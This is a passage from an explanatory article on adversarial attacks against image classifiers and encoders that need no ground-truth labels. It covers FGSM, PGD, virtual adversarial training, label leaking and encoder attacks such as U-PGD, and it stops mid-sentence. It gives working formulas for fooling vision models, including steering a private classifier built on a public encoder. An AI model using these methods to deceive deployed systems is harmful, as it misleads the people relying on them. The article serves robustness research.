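# Adversarial examples built without ground-truth labels: how they are made, what they measure and how they improve robustness

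## What is an adversarial example, and where do labels come in?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model fails on it. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes each pixel too little for a person to notice, and a model that labelled the original "dog" labels the altered version "cat". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces such attacks back to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013 two groups, Szegedy's and Biggio's, independently worked out how to compute adversarial examples for neural networks, and Szegedy's group coined the name. The problem remains unsolved, and *Position* (2025), a paper mostly about language models, describes progress as slow even on small perturbations.

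The standard methods for making adversarial examples, and for training models to resist them, need a label for every image, i.e. the correct answer for that image. Much of this reliance on labels can be avoided.

### The standard attack and the standard defence

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The true label, $y$, is the class that the dataset records as correct. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is small when the model assigns the true label a high probability and large otherwise. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the true label's predicted probability.

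The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss rises or falls as each number in the calculation changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust the image so that the loss rises.

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change an image. Most work limits the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 lets each colour value change by up to four of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 8/255 for the much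 smaller images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ to explain why such a small change can do damage. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. Each value changes only slightly, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and their effects on the output add up. They argue that neural networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen.

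Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the gradient taken at the current point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. A targeted attack instead picks a particular wrong class and takes steps that reduce the loss for that class.

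Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each input that raises the loss most. For the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average loss over the data distribution $D$ low under those changes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images as in ordinary training.

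### Three places where the label enters

Labels appear most visibly in the attack's objective. FGSM and PGD use a loss that depends on the true label $y$, and they change the image to increase that loss. Without $y$, the formula doesn't specify how to change the image.

Researchers also use the true label $y$ to judge whether an attack worked. Croce and colleagues count a perturbation $\delta$ as successful if it stays within the budget and the predicted label on $x+\delta$ differs from $y$. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. If the attack is weak, or if the model's gradients are a poor guide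 for finding perturbations (gradient masking), the model looks more robust than it is.

*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) instead describes a supervised attack as successful when it changes the model's predicted label from the one given to the unaltered input. This test needs no true label, but it measures whether the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

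Finally, the label is the training target. Adversarial training, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, adds adversarial examples "with their correct labels" to the training data. Each altered image keeps the original image's label, without a person inspecting it. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the procedure to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. Copying the label is safe only if the budget is too small to change what the picture shows, and Croce and colleagues rely on budgets chosen to meet that condition.

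The same condition makes it possible to work without labels. If no permitted change can alter the right answer, the model's output should stay the same, whatever the right answer is. An attacker can therefore look for changes that shift the output a lot, and a trainer can penalise those shifts, without either knowing $y$.

Any one use of the label can be removed without removing the others. In Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the preferred training attack pushes an image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The attack therefore doesn't use the true label, but the training loss and the accuracy figures still do. Work on encoders (defined below) has often removed the label from attacks and training but kept it for evaluation. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that earlier researchers had built attacks and robust training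 for these models with unlabelled data, then measured the results on a labelled classification task. A method called unsupervised may thus still need a labelled dataset for evaluation.

### Models that have no classes

For many models, there is no $y$. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, a review by Mohus and Li (2023), contrasts supervised learning, where each training example comes with a correct value, with unsupervised learning, where there is only the data. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an input into a smaller internal representation and rebuilds the input from it, so the input is its own target. Clustering methods group data points by the distances between them and do not need named groups beforehand.

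An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called an embedding. Once the encoder is trained, people use its embeddings for downstream tasks such as classification, image search and captioning. Developers often train encoders by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data and a training task made from the data itself.

Contrastive learning is a common form of this. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a batch of $N$ images becomes $2N$ views, two per image, through random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and the remaining views in the batch serve as negatives. For a positive pair $(i, j)$ with vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ the loss is

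$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when views of the same image lie close together and views of different images lie apart. It has the form of a cross-entropy loss, with "which view is my partner?" in place of "which class is this?". (Strictly, the vectors $z$ come from a small extra network on top of the encoder, which Chen and colleagues discard after training.)

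They evaluate the finished encoder with what most later work calls a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its embeddings, and use the classifier's test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the embeddings. Training and testing the classifier requires labels, so even an encoder trained without labels is usually evaluated with them.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, which applies the contrastive idea to images and text. An image encoder and a text encoder are trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its own text together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can then classify images into classes it was never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. It embeds the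 class names and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

### Two senses of "without labels"

In the weak sense, the attack doesn't use the true label but does use the predictions of a model trained on labelled data. The simplest version, which Kurakin and colleagues recommend, replaces $y$ in the formula with the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. This suits somebody who has a trained classifier and many unlabelled images, but somebody who has only the images can't use it.

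In the strict sense of "label-free", no step uses labels. A developer trains the encoder on unlabelled data, an attack searches for a small change to the input that moves the embedding a long way, and the score comes from comparing embeddings. Petrov and Kwiatkowska designed their robustness measures to meet this standard. The measures assume nothing about the downstream task and don't rely on decision boundaries or underlying classes, even implicitly. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also checked their results against a linear probe, so their study used labels even though the measures do not.

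The two senses are easily confused. An attack that works well with predicted labels shows that an attacker doesn't need the dataset's labels, but training the attacked model may still have required them.

CLIP falls between the two. Radford and colleagues note that researchers who trained image models on accompanying text had variously described their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. A person usually wrote the caption, and it often names the same object that a class label would, though it is not chosen from a fixed list of classes. An attack on CLIP's image encoder that uses only images is label-free in the strict sense if "label" means a class label, but only in the weak sense if "label" means any human description.

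### Why do without labels?

Cost is the plainest reason. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, say that having several crowd workers check each label could be "exorbitantly expensive" for large datasets, and they had people check only the examples that an algorithm had flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, set out to properly relabel the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They trained seven annotators, gave them suggestions from several models, repeatedly revised the class definitions and guidelines during the work, and then began a second round of verification. They conclude that nobody can realistically label at this scale in a single pass. ImageNet's training set is much larger, with 1.28 million images, and CLIP's is about 300 times larger than that.

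For encoders, there is a different and probably better reason to avoid labels. Developers often build on a public encoder because training their own would cost too much, so one encoder may serve many tasks, including some nobody had thought of when it was trained. Petrov and Kwiatkowska stress that labels belong to a particular task. A robustness test that uses dog breeds as labels measures how well the encoder resists attacks on dog-breed recognition, and it is unclear how much this reveals about an image search or captioning system built on the same embeddings.

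Ground-truth labels are also sometimes wrong. Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% for ImageNet's validation set. Volkov and colleagues, who checked that set far more thoroughly, put the figure at about 12% and found that a third of the images should have more than one label. Error rates can be even higher in sets of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for the judges' mistakes.

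A wrong label does harm at every point where adversarial work uses labels. Suppose the dataset calls a sidewinder a horned viper, and the model correctly answers "sidewinder". The attack uses its perturbation budget to push the image away from "horned viper", an answer the model was not giving. The test records a failure before the attack has begun. Adversarial training then teaches the model to answer "horned viper" for that image and for every image within the perturbation budget around it.

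This argument favours the strict sense of "without labels" more than the weak one. Predicted labels also contain errors, often more than the dataset's labels do. Kurakin and colleagues' baseline, an undefended ImageNet classifier, disagreed with the dataset on about a fifth of unaltered images. Replacing the recorded label with the model's prediction may therefore exchange one source of error for a larger one, while comparing embeddings avoids both.

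Another reason is label leaking, a problem named by Kurakin and colleagues that applies mainly to one-step attacks such as FGSM. If perturbations are computed from the true label, a model trained on them can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

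## How can a classifier be attacked without the true label?

Kurakin and colleagues proposed preventing label leaking by computing the perturbation from something other than the true label. Several substitutes can be taken from a trained classifier, because it assigns a probability to every class for any image, labelled or not. The attacks in this section use those probabilities and the model's gradients, so they are label-free only in the weak sense.

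### Another class in place of the true one

The nearest substitute is the predicted label, $\hat{y}$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, \hat{y})\big)$$

When the model is right, the predicted label $\hat{y}$ equals the true label $y$, and the attack is identical to FGSM. The two attacks differ only on images the model already gets wrong, where using $\hat{y}$ pushes the image away from a wrong answer and possibly towards the right one.

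A targeted attack can use the class with the lowest probability, $y_{LL}$, and take a step that makes this class more likely:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced an attack that targets the least likely class, the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, to produce more interesting mistakes. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse two breeds of sled dog. The least likely class usually looks nothing like the true one, so a successful attack might make the model classify a dog as an airplane. The attack fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier on more than 99% of images when it was repeated in small steps.

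The target can also be a class drawn at random. If the draw picks the true class, the attack helps the model classify the input correctly. This happens one time in ten with ten classes, but only one time in a thousand with 1,000 classes.

### The whole output in place of one class

Other attacks use all the probabilities together. Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$. The entropy of the output,

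$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x),$$

is highest when every class is equally likely, so an attacker who increases it makes the model less certain. Kurakin and colleagues tried this as a one-step attack under the name "fast entropy".

The KL divergence compares the output on the altered image with the output on the clean one:

$$D(\delta) = \sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$$

An attacker who maximises $D$ tries to change the output as much as possible, without specifying how it should change. Kurakin and colleagues suggest maximising the cross-entropy between the two outputs. This is equivalent because the two quantities differ only by the entropy of the clean output, which doesn't depend on $\delta$.

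To see how the attacks differ, suppose a classifier gives an image a 70% probability of being a dog, 25% of being a wolf and 5% of being an airplane. It computes these probabilities from a raw score for each class, called a logit. The table shows how fast each attack's objective rises as each logit rises, starting from the clean image. A negative number means the attack pushes that logit down.

| What the attack maximises | Dog | Wolf | Airplane |
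|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the predicted label (dog) | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Log-probability of a random class (here wolf) | −0.70 | +0.75 | −0.05 |
| Log-probability of the least likely class (airplane) | −0.70 | −0.25 | +0.95 |
| Entropy | −0.27 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack on the predicted label mostly raises the score of the nearest rival class, wolf, which is how a classifier comes to mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The attack aimed at the least likely class lowers the scores of both dog and wolf. The entropy attack raises the scores of both rival classes. The KL row contains only zeros, so it gives a one-step attack on the KL divergence no direction in which to change the input.

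### The virtual adversarial direction

In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues found a way to attack the KL divergence despite those zeros. They call the resulting direction "virtual" adversarial because the model's own output replaces the missing label.

The zeros are no accident of the example. $D$ is never negative, and it equals zero when $\delta = 0$, because the two outputs are then identical. The clean image is therefore a minimum of $D$, and a smooth function has no slope at a minimum. Direct calculation gives the same answer, since the probabilities always add up to 1:

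$$\nabla_\delta D\,\big|_{\delta=0} = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\frac{\nabla_x p_k(x)}{p_k(x)} = -\nabla_x \sum_k p_k(x) = -\nabla_x 1 = 0$$

With no slope to use, Miyato and colleagues turn to the curvature. For small perturbations,

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta,$$

where $H$ (from here on a matrix, not the entropy) holds the second derivatives of $D$ at the clean image. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) identifies this matrix as the Fisher information, a standard quantity in statistics:

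$$H = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\nabla_x \log p_k(x)\,\nabla_x \log p_k(x)^T$$

Miyato and colleagues limit the perturbation's Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, instead of the change to each pixel. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that multiplication by $H$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Under the length limit, the best perturbation is $\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is the unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, and it produces a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$.

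Nobody can compute $u$ directly for a realistic image, because $H$ is too large. It has a row and a column for every pixel value, which makes almost 23 billion entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Power iteration approximates $u$ without writing out $H$. It starts from a random unit vector $d$ and repeatedly replaces $d$ with $Hd$, rescaled to length 1. Each round multiplies the part of $d$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The part along $u$ grows fastest, so $d$ turns towards $u$.

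The product $Hd$ is also cheap to approximate. $H$ describes how the gradient of $D$ changes near the clean image, and the gradient at the clean image is zero, so for a tiny number $\xi$

$$Hd \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\,\nabla_\delta D\,\big|_{\delta = \xi d}$$

With one round of power iteration, the whole attack takes three steps:

1. Draw a random unit vector $d$.
2. Move the image by $\xi d$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the KL divergence there.
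3. Set $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$.

The attacker moves the image slightly away from the point where the gradient is zero, then follows the gradient from there. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a longer study of the method, set $\xi$ to one millionth and found that extra rounds brought no benefit. When they trained with the attack on CIFAR-10, the test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They infer that $\lambda_1$ was much larger than the next eigenvalue in their experiments, and they warn that other datasets and models may need more rounds.

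The formula for $H$ supports the warning, because with $K$ classes $H$ has at most $K-1$ positive eigenvalues. A two-class model has only one, so a single round finds the right line. A model with 1,000 classes may have hundreds, and some may be close in size.

Researchers still use the derivation. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a paper on recognising types of radio signal, uses one round of power iteration to alter training signals without labels. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, find the eigenvector without power iteration. They compute one gradient per class, build a $K \times K$ matrix from the gradients, and convert its leading eigenvector into the leading eigenvector of $H$. This is practical for the 10 to 200 classes in their experiments,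 but ImageNet would require 1,000 gradients per image. They then move each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry in the eigenvector. The resulting perturbation stays within a per-pixel budget, but it may not be the best one within that budget.

### A two-class example: which way along the line?

An eigenvector determines the line along which to perturb the input but not the sign, because if $u$ maximises $\delta^T H\delta$, so does $-u$. A logistic classifier with two classes and a single logit $z$ shows why the sign matters. It gives the first class the probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

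Suppose the clean image has a logit of 1, so the model gives the first class a probability of 73.1%. Within the budget, the attacker can move the logit by 1 in either direction.

| Altered logit | Probability of the first class | KL divergence | Second-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.083 | 0.098 |

The approximation is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ times the squared change in the logit. Squaring removes the sign, so the approximation has the same value whether the logit moves to 0, where the model is at the point of changing its answer, or to 2, where the model is only more confident in the answer it already gave.

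In the three-step attack, the random vector $d$ determines the direction. If $d$ raises the logit slightly, the gradient at $\xi d$ points towards raising it further, so about half of all runs end at 2. To prevent this, the attacker can compute the exact KL divergence for both $\delta$ and $-\delta$ and keep the perturbation with the larger divergence. This check always picks the direction that makes a logistic model less confident, but that isn't guaranteed for a deep network. Wei and colleagues' algorithm has no step for choosing the sign.

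Taking many gradient steps doesn't solve the problem either. $D$ rises on both sides of the clean image, so an attack that starts at a logit of 1.01 climbs to 2 and stops there, at the smaller of the two peaks. Several random starts would usually find the larger one.

The example also shows that the output can change a lot without changing the top class. Wei and colleagues raise a similar problem with attacks that use the true label, and call a perturbation a "pseudo-attack" if it raises the loss but leaves the top class unchanged. One of their two methods maximises the sum of the true-label loss and the KL divergence. In the logistic example, if the first class is correct, the label term would break the tie, because the loss rises only in the direction of 0. The predicted label could also break the tie, without using a label from the dataset.

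### Label leaking on ImageNet

The main evidence for label leaking comes from experiments by Kurakin and colleagues on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. In each training batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions, using budgets of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They trained and tested one model with FGSM, and another with the one-step attack towards the least likely class.

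The FGSM model classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of attacked images at $\varepsilon = 8$, so the attack improved its accuracy by about 12 points. At least 12.1% of all test images must have gone from wrong to right, which is more than half of the images the model got wrong when they were clean. The model trained and tested with the least likely class lost accuracy under attack, as expected, from 77.3% on clean images to 73.4% on attacked ones.

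Kurakin and colleagues put this down to the simplicity of one-step attacks, and a linear classifier shows how the label gets into the pixels. If class $k$ has the logit $w_k \cdot x$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k(x)\, w_k - w_y$$

The last term depends on the true label, so a different label would leave a different pattern for the network to learn.

A label counts as leaked if the model classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but misclassifies it when a corresponding attack doesn't use it. By this test, an older classifier of handwritten digits had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected.

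Kurakin and colleagues also compared one-step methods for making the training examples. The table gives the accuracy of each resulting model after 90,000 training steps. All the attacked images come from FGSM, whatever the training method.

| Training examples | Clean | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
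| FGSM (true label) | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Maximum entropy | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Random noise (sign only) | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

Kurakin and colleagues warn that label leaking inflates the accuracy in the FGSM row. Among the methods that don't use the true label, targeting a random class or the least likely class worked best by a wide margin. Training on examples built from the predicted label gained only three points over no adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 8$. They recommend targeting the least likely class or a random class for training, and using the predicted label for testing.

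The paper doesn't explain why the predicted label did so badly in training. The result is odd because the attack is identical to FGSM on every image the model classifies correctly. Leaking may be the reason. A pattern computed from the predicted label only repeats the model's own prediction, so the model gains no new information by reading it. If leaking is the reason, it also produced a large part of the 85.3% in the FGSM row.

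The good scores in the table also show resistance only to one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a model on one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class, then attacked it with the iterative version of the same attack. Its accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ was 3.0%, against 1.8% for an undefended model, so the training gave almost no protection against the iterative attack.

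### Is the true label really to blame?

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw the same effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack towards the least likely class. The network classified 92.3% of clean images correctly, 86.0% of FGSM images at $\varepsilon = 2$, and 95.2% at $\varepsilon = 16$. The test attack used the true label, but the network had not trained on any perturbations computed that way, so it had no direct opportunity to learn to infer the label from them.

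Na and colleagues explain leaking by the shape of the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image. They measured how this gradient correlated with the gradient at the attacked image. After adversarial training, the correlation turned slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss and makes the image easier to classify. They also found that gradients at FGSM images were similar to those at images made with the least-likely class, so training on one kind of image reshapes the loss around the other. On this account, any one-step training can cause leaking.

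Kurakin and colleagues' results partly agree. They report that the effect vanishes when the attack doesn't use the true label, but in that experiment they used the least likely class for both training and testing. When they trained a model on the least likely class and tested it with other one-step attacks, accuracy sometimes rose with the budget, and they attributed this to leaking. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. The size of the FGSM scores suggests that learning to read the label adds to the effect, but Na and colleagues' result shows that it can't be the only cause.

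Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, object on different grounds to training with one-step attacks towards the least likely or a random class. Training needs strong attacks, and they found these weaker than FGSM. On CIFAR-100, FGSM reduced accuracy the most, both for a normally trained network and for networks trained against each of the three attacks. They saw similar trends on two other datasets and chose FGSM for their own training method.

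On ImageNet, however, the ranking seems to be reversed. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack towards the least likely class reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 27.2% at $\varepsilon = 8$, while FGSM reduced that of a similar model, trained for fewer steps, to 37.9%. Which one-step attack is stronger therefore appears to depend on the dataset and the model.

Vivek and colleagues also tested FGSM-trained networks on attacks computed from copies saved earlier in training. Attacks from some of the early copies did much more damage than those from the finished network. Training had left the finished network with gradients that produce weak attacks, a case of gradient masking.

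### Iterative attacks and current practice

An iterative attack such as PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can change direction if the loss begins to fall. Its final perturbation is also more varied, which makes it harder for a network to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared under iterative attacks, even with the true label in the objective. However, training on these attacks gave them no benefit, and they suspected that their models were too small.

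Mądry and colleagues succeeded on smaller images, and their comparison shows how misleading the scores against one-step attacks had been. They trained two copies of a wide network on CIFAR-10, allowing attacks to change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training attack | Clean | Tested with FGSM | Tested with 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

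The first network looks almost perfect when tested only with FGSM, but PGD fools it on every image. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can overfit. They found FGSM a reasonable training attack at small perturbation budgets, because the loss is then often close to linear. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists avoiding label leaking as one advantage of PGD training.

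Researchers now usually test classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) calls it the standard way to measure robustness reliably, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it. All four attacks are iterative, and two of them aim at chosen wrong classes, so a stronger form of the targeted attack is still in use. With tests like these, the advice to keep the true label out of the attack no longer serves its original purpose.

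One-step attacks are still used for training because they need little compute, and the old problem still occurs. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls it catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero during one-step training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that accuracy under FGSM jumps at the same moment, around the 13th pass through the data, and finds the same collapse with another one-step attack.

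Later work links the collapse to the patterns Kurakin and Na described. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that FGSM then pushes most misclassified clean images to their true class. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the attack lowers the loss on a few images even before the collapse, and uses these images as a warning sign.

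The usual remedy for catastrophic overfitting is to add random noise to the image before the gradient step. This adds almost no computation, but it fails at larger perturbation budgets and can also fail at ordinary ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training with added noise collapsed in one of three runs on CIFAR-10. Training with a modified gradient step reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and required 1.42 times as much computation as plain FGSM training. Other remedies penalise the abnormal examples, or stop training when accuracy under PGD starts to drop. These remedies address the shape of the loss, and the attack still uses the true label.

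## How can a model that has no classes be attacked?

An encoder outputs a vector and no class probabilities, so an attacker can't use the predicted label, the least likely class or the entropy. The attacker can instead replace the classification loss with the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered images, or with the encoder's training loss. The rest of FGSM and PGD stays the same. If the encoder's training used no labels, the attack is label-free in the strict sense.

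### Moving the embedding

Petrov and Kwiatkowska write $d(r, r')$ for any measure of the difference between two embeddings that is never negative and is zero only when the embeddings are identical. Examples are Euclidean distance and, if the embeddings are probability distributions, the KL divergence. The attacker must be able to run the encoder $f$ and compute its gradients, but doesn't need to know anything about its downstream tasks.

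Their one-step attack, U-FGSM (U for unsupervised), is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\Big(x + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, d(f(x), f(x+\eta))\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a very small perturbation. The attack needs $\eta$ for the same reason that virtual adversarial training needs its random vector: the gradient of the distance is zero at the clean image.

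The attacker must also treat the clean embedding $f(x)$ as a constant when computing the gradient. In a linear encoder, $f(x+\eta) - f(x)$ is the same for every $x$, so differentiating through both embeddings would again give a gradient of zero.

For an encoder that maps two pixels to $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, with squared distance as $d$, the gradient is $2(2\eta_1 - \eta_2)$ times the vector $(2, -1)$, which is zero when $\eta = 0$. If $\eta$ raises $z$ slightly, the attack adds $\alpha$ to the first pixel and subtracts it from the second, so $z$ rises by $3\alpha$. If $\eta$ lowers $z$, the attack does the reverse and $z$ falls by $3\alpha$. The random start determines the direction, as it did for the two-class classifier, but here both directions move the embedding equally far.

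The targeted version moves the embedding of one image, $x_i$, towards that of another, $x_j$:

$$x_i^{\to j} = \text{clip}\Big(x_i - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i}\, d(f(x_i), f(x_j))\big)\Big)$$

It doesn't need $\eta$, because the two embeddings are already some distance apart.

U-PGD repeats the step and returns inside the budget each time. It starts from a point drawn uniformly from the whole budget, which also deals with the zero gradient:

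$$x^0 = \text{clip}(x + u), \qquad u \sim \text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n$$

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big[x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}\, d(f(x^t), f(x))\big)\big]\Big)$$

For a targeted attack, the plus sign before $\alpha$ becomes a minus and $f(x_j)$ replaces $f(x)$.

The targeted attack matters most to people who build products on a public encoder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe an attacker who can download the encoder but cannot access the private classifier built on it. The attacker alters a photograph of a cat until its embedding is close to that of a dog. The classifier receives only the embedding, so it will probably label the photograph "dog". The untargeted attack has no such clear sign of success, because every perturbation moves the embedding a little and no threshold defines how far is too far.

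### Attacking the training loss

The attacker can also maximise the loss that the encoder learned to minimise. For a contrastive encoder, Petrov and Kwiatkowska give the attack that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020 as PGD on

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x')\cdot f(\kappa(x))/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(f(x')\cdot f(\kappa(x))/\tau\big) + \exp\big(f(x')\cdot f(\sigma(x))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $\kappa(x)$ is another view of the original, such as a different crop, and $\sigma(x)$ is a different image. Raising $L$ makes $x'$ look less like $\kappa(x)$ and more like $\sigma(x)$.

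In effect, this is an ordinary attack on a classifier whose correct answer, the partner view, the attacker knows without any labelling.

With several other images in the denominator, the gradient shows where the attack sends the embedding. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the softmax assigns to the true partner and $p_k$ the probability it assigns to image $k$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\sum_k p_k f(x_k) - (1-p_+)\,f(\kappa(x))\Big]$$

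Suppose the altered image has an inner product of 0.8 with its partner and of 0.5 and 0 with two other images, and $\tau = 0.5$. The probabilities are then 57%, 31% and 12%. The attack pushes the embedding away from the partner with a weight of 0.43 and towards the other two images with weights of 0.31 and 0.12. As in the attack on the predicted label, the nearest rival gets more weight than the other rivals. The gradient is generally not zero at the clean image, so this attack can start there.

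Ho and Vasconcelos, also in 2020, attacked a whole batch at once:

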